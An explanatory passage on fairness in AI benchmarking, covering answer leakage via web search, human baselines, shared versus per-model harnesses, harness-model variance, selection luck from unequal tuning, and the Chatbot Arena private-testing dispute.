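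In this case, the knowledge of the task is on the web rather than in the tool. A search engine can be a fair aid when a benchmark is new but return the answers a year later, after people have posted the solutions. The result won't transfer either, because finding a page of benchmark answers helps only with that benchmark, whereas skill at finding and judging sources helps a user with a new question.

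Suppose an agent with web search solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that it opened a page containing the answer on 15 of those 70. It might have solved some of the 15 anyway, so its score without the leak is somewhere between 55% and 70%. Rerunning those tasks with the pages blocked would narrow the range. Until then, we can't safely assume that the agent would solve at least 70% of new tasks of the same kind.

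Search can also make a score too low. BrowseComp tests how well agents find information on the live web. Zhu and colleagues report that the team behind a later version, BrowseComp-Plus, found many of the original answers changed or inaccessible when it saved copies of the pages. They also trace individual failures in another test to an outdated search snippet, a site that refused access, and a change in the search index. The grader marked those answers wrong, and the cause would not have been visible in the model's reasoning. The same model in the same harness could therefore score differently a month later.

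A saved copy of the relevant pages, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, makes runs repeatable and lets evaluators remove pages that contain the answers. It is less realistic, since users search a web that keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues accept this loss of realism when the purpose is to compare models. An evaluator who wants to know what a product can do today has more reason to use the live web, while blocking some sites and using new questions. ARC Prize turns search off because a model's queries could expose the test's private games.

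### Equal tools for people

An aid can also distort a comparison with people. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure, so that neither benefits from extra information or strategy. It tested each game on ten members of the public, who got no instructions and used no outside tools. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved.

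When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. Games that failed this requirement went back to their designers. To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes someone near the middle, such as the third of four or five. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. On those same games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, which is much closer to the average tester's estimated score.

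The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts and plans as they played, whereas the official harness erased GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. Retaining that reasoning therefore makes the comparison with people more equal, although a model that can reread dozens of exact grids has a better record of the game than most people could remember.

Python is different because the human testers had nothing like it. A model that can run code could write a simulation of the game and try hundreds of plans in it, and none of those trials would count as actions. A person without a computer would have to try many of those plans in the game itself, and each attempt would lower the score. A fair human baseline for such a harness would come from people who could also write and run code.

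If a model can search the web and the people it is compared with can't, its lead may come from the search engine. If those people are allowed to search months later, they may find different pages. Evaluators who can afford it could test people with and without search. If search raises people's scores as much as the model's, the model's gain is weak evidence that it is especially good at using search.

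## Should models be compared in one shared harness or each in its best one?

Comparisons between people and models are fairer when both have the same tools, but researchers disagree about whether models should also have the same tools when compared with each other. A shared harness makes the conditions equal, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. If each model runs in its best harness, the scores also depend on who built the harnesses and how many the evaluator tried.

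### The case for one harness

Zhu and colleagues want a shared harness so that readers can attribute score differences to the models. They would use the same software to build prompts, store memory and handle tool requests for every model on every benchmark. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and environment, since those define what it tests. They recommend smolagents, an open-source harness, as the reference.

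Zhu and colleagues also draw an analogy to graphics card benchmarks. A graphics card can't run by itself, so testers put every card into the same computer with the same driver software and treat the result as a measurement of the card. If the reference computer changes, they don't compare the new scores with the old ones. Zhu and colleagues want a similar rule for agents. Every score would include the harness's version number, and nobody would compare scores across versions. This would let the standard improve as the technology does.

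An evaluator could also use Claude Code or Codex as the shared harness, since many people already work with them. Zhu and colleagues object that a developer designs such a product around its own models, so testing a rival's model in it would mostly measure how well that model works with software made for another. These products also tend to be closed-source and built mainly for coding, which makes them a poor standard for other kinds of work.

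### How a shared harness can favor some models

The wind-tunnel analogy is weaker when the fixed conditions favor some wings over others. A wing that performs best at low speed may do badly at high speed, so engineers test wings at the speeds the aircraft will fly. But people use models in many different harnesses, and no single one represents them all.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2. In Terminus-2, the model works only through a command line.

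| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 |

Each column compares the models in one shared harness, and OpenAI makes all three, so Codex doesn't give one company's models an advantage here. But the full model leads nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 and by less than 3 in Codex. Someone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would greatly overestimate how much a Codex user gains by paying for the larger model.

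A shared harness can lower scores a lot without distorting the comparison between models. Zhu and colleagues cite HAL's general-purpose harness as evidence that a common standard is practical. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report models' scores on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in that harness and in SWE-agent, which is specialized for coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. But OpenAI's o4-mini lost almost 48 points, so HAL's harness put it at a disadvantage against the other two. An evaluator who used only HAL's harness could not have known which models' scores it lowered most.

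### Locked harnesses and grids

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked design, every model runs in one stated harness. In a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, every model runs in every harness, while the tasks, computer environment, grader and stopping rules stay the same. With either design, they want evaluators to disclose a standard list of harness settings.

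A grid lets an evaluator measure how much scores vary with the harness and how much with the model. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Harness variance, HV, is calculated separately for each model, and model variance, MV, separately for each harness:

HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across the harnesses

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across the models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Their minimal harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarized old steps and retried some failures. The full harness also made the model check its work and could return to an earlier point when something went wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the variances in the last column and row.

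| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 13.7 |
| MV | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

HV averages 18.5 and MV averages 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use this result and published examples to argue that harness choice often matters at least as much as model choice. They limit the claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar strength.

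The total variance in the grid also splits into three parts: 16.7 from differences between the harnesses' average scores, 0.6 from differences between the models' averages, and 1.8 from the interaction, which is particular pairs doing better or worse than those averages predict. *MedicalHarness* proves that the interaction adds equally to average HV and average MV, so the harness and model parts alone determine which is larger. Most of the average MV of 2.4 here is interaction, so the three models hardly differed overall. Their differences within each harness came mainly from how well particular models and harnesses matched, or from chance.

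The choice of models and harnesses made a high ratio likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard were within a point of one another, and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Of the 100 tasks, 91 would take a person less than an hour. The researchers don't claim that a ratio of 7.8 is typical. They also concede that "similar strength" is hard to define, because the leaderboard scores they used to judge it depend on harnesses too.

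*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in Terminus-2 and in its developer's native harness. It found, by contrast, that the range between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty. This doesn't refute the claim by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who had in mind models much closer in ability than these, which ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

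*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a better test because it pairs several models of similar strength with harnesses that people use. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, once each. The tasks include cleaning sales data, repairing software and collecting documents from job applicants. Programs check the finished files and give credit for each part done correctly, but an agent gets zero if it breaks a safety rule, for example by disclosing sensitive data.

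With all ten models, the ratio of average HV to average MV is about 0.55, so scores varied more with the model than with the harness. Leaving out the two weakest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, raises the ratio to about 0.96. Also leaving out the weakest harness, Nanobot, lowers it to about 0.6. Because removing one harness changes the ratio this much, it is weak evidence about harnesses and models in general. For similar models in established harnesses, these results suggest that the choice of harness affects scores roughly as much as the choice of model, though somewhat less.

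*MedicalHarness* found that harnesses mattered less on medical tasks. Across five open models and five harnesses, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

### One pair of models in seven harnesses

Two of the models in Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, show how the choice of policy can decide a close comparison. These are their mean scores out of 100:

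| Harness | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Codex | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| OpenCode | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| OpenClaw | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Hermes | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| Goose | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Nanobot | 64.5 | 64.2 |

Luna scores a point higher than Terra when both run in Claude Code, but Terra leads by slightly more when both run in Goose, so an evaluator who used only one harness could report either model as better. When each model runs in its best harness, the scores are 69.5 and 69.6, and both models average 67.5 across all seven harnesses.

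These leads are too small to rely on. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and in two comparisons between harnesses they report margins of error of about 3.5 points either way. A lead of one point could easily be chance, and the two models are probably about equally good at these tasks. They differ much more in price. Luna cost less than 2 cents per task in Claude Code, while Terra cost 13 cents in Goose.

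Other pairs in the grid fit together much worse. Yao and colleagues measure this with an interaction residual:

residual = pair's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Kimi-K3 averaged 66.0 across the seven harnesses, and Claude Code averaged 65.9 across the ten models. Both are about a point above the overall average of 65.0. Kimi-K3 scored 60 in Claude Code, about 7 points below the 67 it would have scored if those two advantages added up. In OpenCode it scored 69.5, the third-highest score in that harness.

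A residual depends on which other models are in the grid. GLM-5.3-Flash has a residual of +4.6 in Goose, but this falls to +1.9 if Qwen is left out of the calculation. Qwen scored only 25.9 in Goose, which lowered the harness's average and made every other model look better suited to Goose by comparison. Qwen scored low partly because it kept trying to use a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line.

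Picking each model's best harness from a table like this also favors lucky scores, for the same reason that reporting the best of many setups does. Yao and colleagues therefore used training tasks to choose one harness for all ten models and, separately, a harness for each model, then scored both choices on held-out tasks. They kept tasks with the same grading template on the same side of the split, so that no harness was chosen using tasks nearly identical to the held-out ones.

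Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of held-out tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, depending on the task grouping. That is a worthwhile gain on a benchmark where agents fully completed only about 26% of tasks. The mean score changed by no more than 0.14 points, and it fell in one of the two groupings. By mean score, one well-chosen shared harness did about as well as a separate choice for every model. Many of the apparent best harnesses in the mean-score table, including Claude Code for Luna, may be little more than noise.

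But Yao and colleagues chose their shared harness because it performed well across all ten models. An evaluator who chose one for convenience might get much worse results. Goose, for example, would have worked adequately for most of the models but very badly for Qwen.

### Larger reversals

Some rankings reverse by far more than a point. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The table gives the percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Claude and GPT each solved.

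| Setup | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Pi | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| Own developer's harness | 49.2 | 55.6 |
| Best harness tried | 57.1 | 60.3 |

In locked comparisons, where every model runs in the same harness, Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in Pi. GPT leads by 6 points when each model runs in its own developer's harness, and by 3 points, or two tasks, when each runs in its best harness of those tried.

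Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. Claude led by five tasks in OpenHands, which could be chance, but GPT led by 19 in Pi, which is very unlikely to be. The models' relative performance therefore depends on the harness, though it is less certain that Claude would still lead in OpenHands if someone repeated the test.

Part of the explanation is how each harness handles a command that never finishes. Pi's command line has no default time limit, so an agent can wait on a stuck command until the attempt runs out of time. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in Pi. The other harnesses set limits by default, so when a command reaches the limit, the model sees an error and can try something else.

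Remembering to set a time limit is a real skill, and Pi tests it in a way that the other harnesses don't. But someone who plans to use a harness with built-in limits doesn't need the model to have that skill. For them, Pi's results may be a poor guide to which model to choose, even though both models ran under the same conditions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found another large reversal, this time running every task four times. On 45 software repairs, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8% in OpenCode and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 32.2%. In Codex, MiniMax fell to 30.6% and DeepSeek led with 36.1%. DeepSeek's lead in Codex is small, and the order changed mainly because MiniMax lost about half its score; DeepSeek gained only about four points.

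Some reversals in these studies deserve little weight. In the grid from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, there are nine ways to compare two models across two harnesses, and the models changed places in six of them. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem on a customer-service test. Changing the harness moved the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by up to 27 points and changed its rank against two Claude models. But chance alone could move a score from a single run by about 13 points, so the changes in rank may not be real.

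### Is a model's native harness its best one?

A model doesn't always score highest in its developer's own harness, according to October 2026 results from Li and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 5 points higher in another harness than in Codex on each of the three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 1 and 3.5 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points higher in OpenHands.

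Most of those gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but Harness-Bench shows the same pattern for Codex. On the general tasks, all three GPT-5.6 models scored higher in at least four other harnesses than in Codex. On a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, Codex was the best harness for two of the three models. A developer builds its harness for its customers' everyday work, which may differ from what a benchmark requires.

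Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen on all three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, 6 to 11 points above its score in the next-best harness. But openJiuwen is a set of components rather than a finished coding agent, so the researchers assembled the harness themselves. On two of the benchmarks, they also had it show the model how much time was left. A harness built for a study may have advantages that a ready-made product lacks. Comparisons of models in their best harnesses are harder to interpret when some of those harnesses have had more work put into them than others.

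The best harness depends on the task as well. It changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. In Harness-Bench, Gemma-4-31B's completion rate was 8 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose on tasks that involved recovering from errors, but 7 points lower on the rest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found in leaderboard data that how well a model or harness suits a particular task explains more of the variation in results than its general strength does. The harness that scores best on a whole benchmark may therefore be the wrong one for many of its tasks.

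### What makes a shared harness fair

For a fair comparison, a shared harness needs to hold every model back by about the same amount, even if it doesn't bring out the best in each one. One way to check this is with a measure that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed for choosing harnesses. For each benchmark, they find a model's best score across the four harnesses they tested, then calculate what share of that score the model keeps in each of the others. They count credit only from runs that end normally with something to grade, and average the shares over six benchmarks.

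| Harness | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| Pi | 74 | 76 | 82 |
| Codex | 72 | 60 | 91 |
| DeepAgents | 61 | 61 | 71 |

OpenCode is a reasonable common harness for comparing the three models because they all keep nearly the same share of their best performance in it. Codex isn't, because Qwen does better in it than in any of the other three harnesses, while Kimi loses 40% of its score. Pi lowers the scores more than OpenCode does, but it affects the three models much more evenly than Codex does.

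Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a harness chosen using some models would suit a model left out of the choice. They left out each of the three models in turn and chose the best harness for the other two, which was OpenCode every time. OpenCode was also the best harness for MiniMax and Kimi, and for Qwen it was less than 3 points behind Codex. This is encouraging for anyone who has to choose a harness before the next model appears, but the test covered only three models.

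An average over six benchmarks can also hide a bad mismatch between a model and a harness on one of them. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long histories, MiniMax scored 87% in Codex and 21% in OpenCode, while Kimi scored 54% in Codex and 28% in OpenCode. MiniMax therefore leads by 33 points in Codex but trails by 7 in OpenCode, the harness that looked fair on average. An evaluator would need to check that a harness is fair on the specific benchmark they are using.

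### Publishing both numbers

The newer results complicate Epoch AI's advice to compare models in a standardized harness and measure the frontier with leading products. Two standard harnesses may rank models in opposite orders, as OpenHands and Pi did. An evaluator who wants to know how far the best systems have come should try more than the developer's own product, since GPT-6 Astra got its highest score outside its developer's product on all three benchmarks.

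Another proposal is to report two scores for each model, one from a shared harness and one from its developer's preferred setup. Outside auditors could run both, so companies wouldn't grade their own models. ARC Prize already tests some models both ways on ARC-AGI-3, and Shi and colleagues did so for every model in their main study.

Reporting both comparisons can show readers that a ranking depends on the harness. With OpenHands as the shared harness, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points, but it trails by 6 when each model runs in its developer's harness, so this evidence doesn't show that either model is better. When the two comparisons agree, a ranking is more believable, although it could still change in a third harness. For example, if the evaluator had chosen Pi instead of OpenHands, both comparisons would have favored GPT-6 Astra, and readers would have had no sign that the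 ranking could reverse.

Two scores per model don't show why the developers' setups produce different results. If each developer's harness runs only that developer's models, a high score could come from a strong model, a strong harness or a good match between them. Also running each model in the other developer's harness would help separate these explanations, and for two companies this requires only a two-by-two grid of models and harnesses. Some developers have no harness of their own, so someone would have to choose or build one for them.

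A grid of models and harnesses can be cheap to run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the cost of model usage for their nine combinations at about $216. Longer tasks cost far more. Claude Opus 5 cost about $20 per task in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4, or nearly $1,300 for one run of the 63 tasks, and Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on their 54 benchmarks. An evaluator who can't afford a full grid could run every model in one harness and then rerun only the closest competitors in a second, since their rankings are the most likely to change.

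## What happens when some systems are tuned harder than others?

Comparing models in their best harnesses is fair only if equal effort went into finding each model's best harness. That rarely happens. A company may spend months on the harness for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's.

Unequal tuning biases a comparison in two ways. The model that gets more tuning actually performs better, and trying more setups also gives it more chances to get a high score by luck. Scoring the chosen setup on fresh tasks removes the effect of luck but not the advantage of the extra tuning.

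### Real gains from extra work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced its time horizons, METR disclosed that it put more effort into elicitation for some models than for others. It tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. The researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks each on elicitation for OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models in the same harnesses with at most minor changes. They say that good elicitation can make a very large difference, and they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

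The researchers ran o1 in Triframe, rather than the simpler harness they used for most models, because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. Testing o1 in the simpler harness might have badly underestimated its capabilities. But nobody knows how much an older model such as GPT-4o would have gained from the same weeks of work.

Uneven effort can also distort a trend. In this study, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, and o1's was 39 minutes. Suppose the three weeks of extra engineering had raised o1's horizon by half, from 26 minutes. The trend takes about four months to rise that much, so readers would mistake the engineering for four months of progress in AI.

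If under-tuning lowered every model's measured time horizon by the same factor, the trend line would be too low but its slope would be right. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizons would delay their forecast of month-long tasks by only about 0.6 years. An error in the slope would affect the forecast much more, and the slope comes out too steep if evaluators put more work into tuning newer models.

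Starace points out that forecasts also have this problem when they combine scores from teams that each used their own best harness. The error can be large. In research Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR's set has since grown to 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Adding tasks reduces chance error but can't correct for uneven elicitation effort.

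### Luck from trying more setups

Suppose an evaluator tries ten setups that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%, and scores each one on its own random draw of 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

Some of the ten scores will be above 60% and some below. The errors follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the highest of ten draws from such a curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle. The expected best score is therefore

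60 + 1.54 × 4.9 ≈ 67.5%

An evaluator who reports only this score will seem to have gained 7.5 points from tuning, even though tuning achieved nothing. An equally good rival system tested in one setup would average 60%.

In practice, evaluators usually run all their setups on the same tasks, which reduces the problem. If the tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and this doesn't help any one setup come out on top. Only luck that differs between setups can do that. If ρ is the correlation between the chance errors of any two setups, then

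expected best of ten ≈ true rate + 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the inflation is half as large. The table shows the expected best score for different numbers of equally good setups.

| Setups tried | Separate tasks (%) | Same tasks, ρ = 0.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| 5 | 65.7 | 62.8 |
| 10 | 67.5 | 63.8 |
| 20 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
| 50 | 71.0 | 65.5 |

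Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success across tasks. That makes 0.75 a plausible value, but they compared models rather than setups and averaged about eight runs per task. Luck affects single runs more than averages, so the correlation between single runs would be lower and the inflation larger.

A fresh test set removes the inflation because a setup's luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over to new ones. If the evaluator picks the winner and then scores it on 100 new tasks, the expected result is 60%. Each fresh set works only once, because if the evaluator sees the result, tunes further and tests on the same tasks again, those tasks have become a development set.

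Real differences between setups still show up on the fresh test. Suppose the ten true rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each setup again gets its own 100 tasks. The best score will average about 68.8%, while the winner's true rate will average about 62.4%. Of the 8.8 points that tuning seemed to add, 2.4 are real and 6.4 are luck. A rival tested in only one setup had no chance to gain those 2.4 points, so the comparison is unequal even without the luck. The real gain can also be very small, as in Harness-Bench, where choosing a harness for each model barely changed mean scores on held-out tasks.

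### Under-tuned baselines

Uneven tuning was a problem in machine-learning research long before researchers tested agents. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with older ones, called baselines, and they have more reason to tune their own. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies in which more tuning alone could produce an improvement, and others in which supposedly superior methods were no better than the baselines.

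Tuning in those papers mostly meant choosing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training a model, such as how quickly it learns. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of two programs that classify the sentiment of a sentence. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the other used a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. A researcher who ran five trials and one who ran 50 would therefore have reached opposite conclusions, each correct for that number of trials.

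They therefore proposed reporting the expected best score after *n* trials, for every *n* up to the number actually run. If V is the score of a random trial, the best of *n* trials is at most *v* only when all of them are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all score below *v* leaves the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The expected best is then

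E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the scores observed. For example, suppose five trials score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The average is 60, which is what one trial would be expected to give. With two trials, the probability that the best is 70 is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and doing the same for the other scores gives an expected best of 64. A reader learns that a second trial is worth about 4 points.

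*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula can count the same trial twice, as if a researcher could use a second trial to repeat settings already tried. Averaging the better score from each of the ten distinct pairs in the example gives 65 instead of 64. The error can matter in a close comparison. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 trials, the original formula ranked the wrong neural network first of two for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

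Both versions assume that the trials are independent random draws. This suits a random search over settings but not harness design, where engineers use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. An evaluator can still plot the best score reached after each attempt or each day of work to show whether a model was still improving when tuning stopped. These curves use development scores, and picking the best of them favors lucky runs, so the final setup still needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used for tuning.

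Dodge and colleagues also explain that if the system with less tuning wins, giving it more wouldn't change the result, but if the system with more tuning wins, the cause could be the system, the tuning or both. In METR's study, o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes with at most minor changes to an existing harness, so its lead over the heavily tuned o1 is not the result of extra work on o3. o1's lead over GPT-4o is less certain, because o1's extra tuning could account for some or all of it.

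### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known recent dispute over unequal testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by users' votes. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the one they chose. It counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

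To see how much a company could gain this way, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with nine models in between. The gap between the identical copies must be due to chance, but the larger gap may include a real difference in quality.

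LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

LMArena's objection to a simulation in the paper is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated how the best score rises as a company tests more versions. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. As LMArena points out, the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real.

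LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 Elo points to the best score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes, which is small but can still change a close ranking. The best score among 50 equally good versions is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. The scores of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard error nearer 10. With a standard error that large, picking the best of 50 scores would add roughly twice as many points through luck.

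LMArena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. This is a fair point about the part of the gain that comes from choosing a better model, but not every company had as many versions to choose from. Each private test also gives the company prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues found that testing three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

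Those prompts may be useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and has a language model judge the answers, so the result may not hold for live human votes.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to stop companies from withdrawing scores and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena didn't agree to either. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

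Arena's April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the ten-version threshold. Arena now treats any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. The new votes act as a fresh test set, which removes the advantage of picking a version that scored well by luck, but a company that tests 27 versions still gets a better choice of models and more data than one that tests a single version.

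### What would equal effort mean?

Even spending the same effort on every model favors some models over others, and which ones it favors depends on how effort is measured.

Giving each model the same amount of staff time favors models the engineers already know. Someone who has worked with Claude Code for a year will probably get more out of a Claude model in two weeks than out of an unfamiliar one. Dodge and colleagues note that past experience has already narrowed the settings worth trying for popular methods, and that the benefit of this is often impossible to measure. Equal time also favors fast models, because engineers can test more ideas on them in a day.

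**An equal number of trials** favors models that are easy to tune. Suppose one model does well in half of reasonable harnesses and another does even better, but in only one harness out of 50. Ten random trials will almost certainly find a good harness for the first model, but have only about an 18% chance of finding the second model's best one. Dodge and colleagues similarly argue that an equal number of trials isn't necessarily fair to two methods with different sets of possible settings. Counting trials also favors expensive models, because a trial counts the same whether it costs $2 or $200.

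**Equal money** has the opposite effect if it covers only the cost of running the models. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna cost less than 2 cents per task and GPT-5.6 Terra cost 13 cents, each in its best harness. With a development set of 100 tasks, $100 would pay for at least 50 trials with Luna but only seven with Terra.

Including wages almost eliminates this difference. Two 40-hour weeks cost about $11,500 at $143.61 an hour, the engineer's salary Kwa and colleagues use for comparison. Equal spending is then nearly the same as equal staff time, unless the tests themselves are very expensive.

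Tuning until gains stop comes closest to measuring the most a model can do, because it allows more work on models that need it. It favors models that improve steadily over those that improve only after a long series of failures. It also depends on the evaluator noticing small gains. If a new setup is 2 percentage points better than the old one and the evaluator tests each on a different set of 100 tasks, the new one has nearly a 40% chance of scoring no higher, so the evaluator could easily conclude that gains had stopped when they hadn't.

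How to tune the models depends on what the comparison is for. A company with a fixed budget for setting up an agent should spend the same amount on each model, including wages, because its own engineers will face the same limit. A researcher who wants to know which model has the higher ceiling has more reason to tune each one until it stops improving. If there isn't enough money to do this for every model, the extra tuning should go to whichever one is behind, because if it still loses after more tuning than the leader got, unequal effort can't be the reason.

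### Giving every model the same training

Some of the unequal tuning happens before the evaluator receives the models. One developer may have trained its model on many questions like those in a test, and another may not have. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and argue that it can explain why one family of models seems better than another. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before testing.

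In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, tried three learning rates, and used separate validation data to pick the best version. Then they checked how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

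One result suggests that the fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed between the models, rather than creating the new rankings itself. Among base models, which have had no training in following instructions, those that predicted ordinary text better before any fine-tuning usually ranked higher after it, with an average τ of 0.78.

A ranking that benchmarks agree on can still be wrong for some purposes. If a developer has trained its model thoroughly on medical questions, the model really is better at them, and a hospital planning to use it unchanged should count that in its favor. Equal fine-tuning removes much of this advantage, so it is more useful to someone choosing a model to train further. The researchers recommend it alongside ordinary testing, not as a replacement.

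The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for the largest ones. The method is also harder to use when a benchmark comes without training data, as many newer ones do, or when a company doesn't let outsiders fine-tune its models easily, as is the case with some. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Including those benchmarks might have lowered the agreement.

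*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning version that needs no separate training data. This version made the rankings on two math benchmarks more similar and was more stable than ordinary fine-tuning on a reasoning benchmark.

Fine-tuning all agents equally would again raise the question of which harness to use. The training examples show an agent working in a particular harness, and a model trained on them can become dependent on that harness. An evaluator would have to give every model the same training data without making them all dependent on a harness that suits only some of them.

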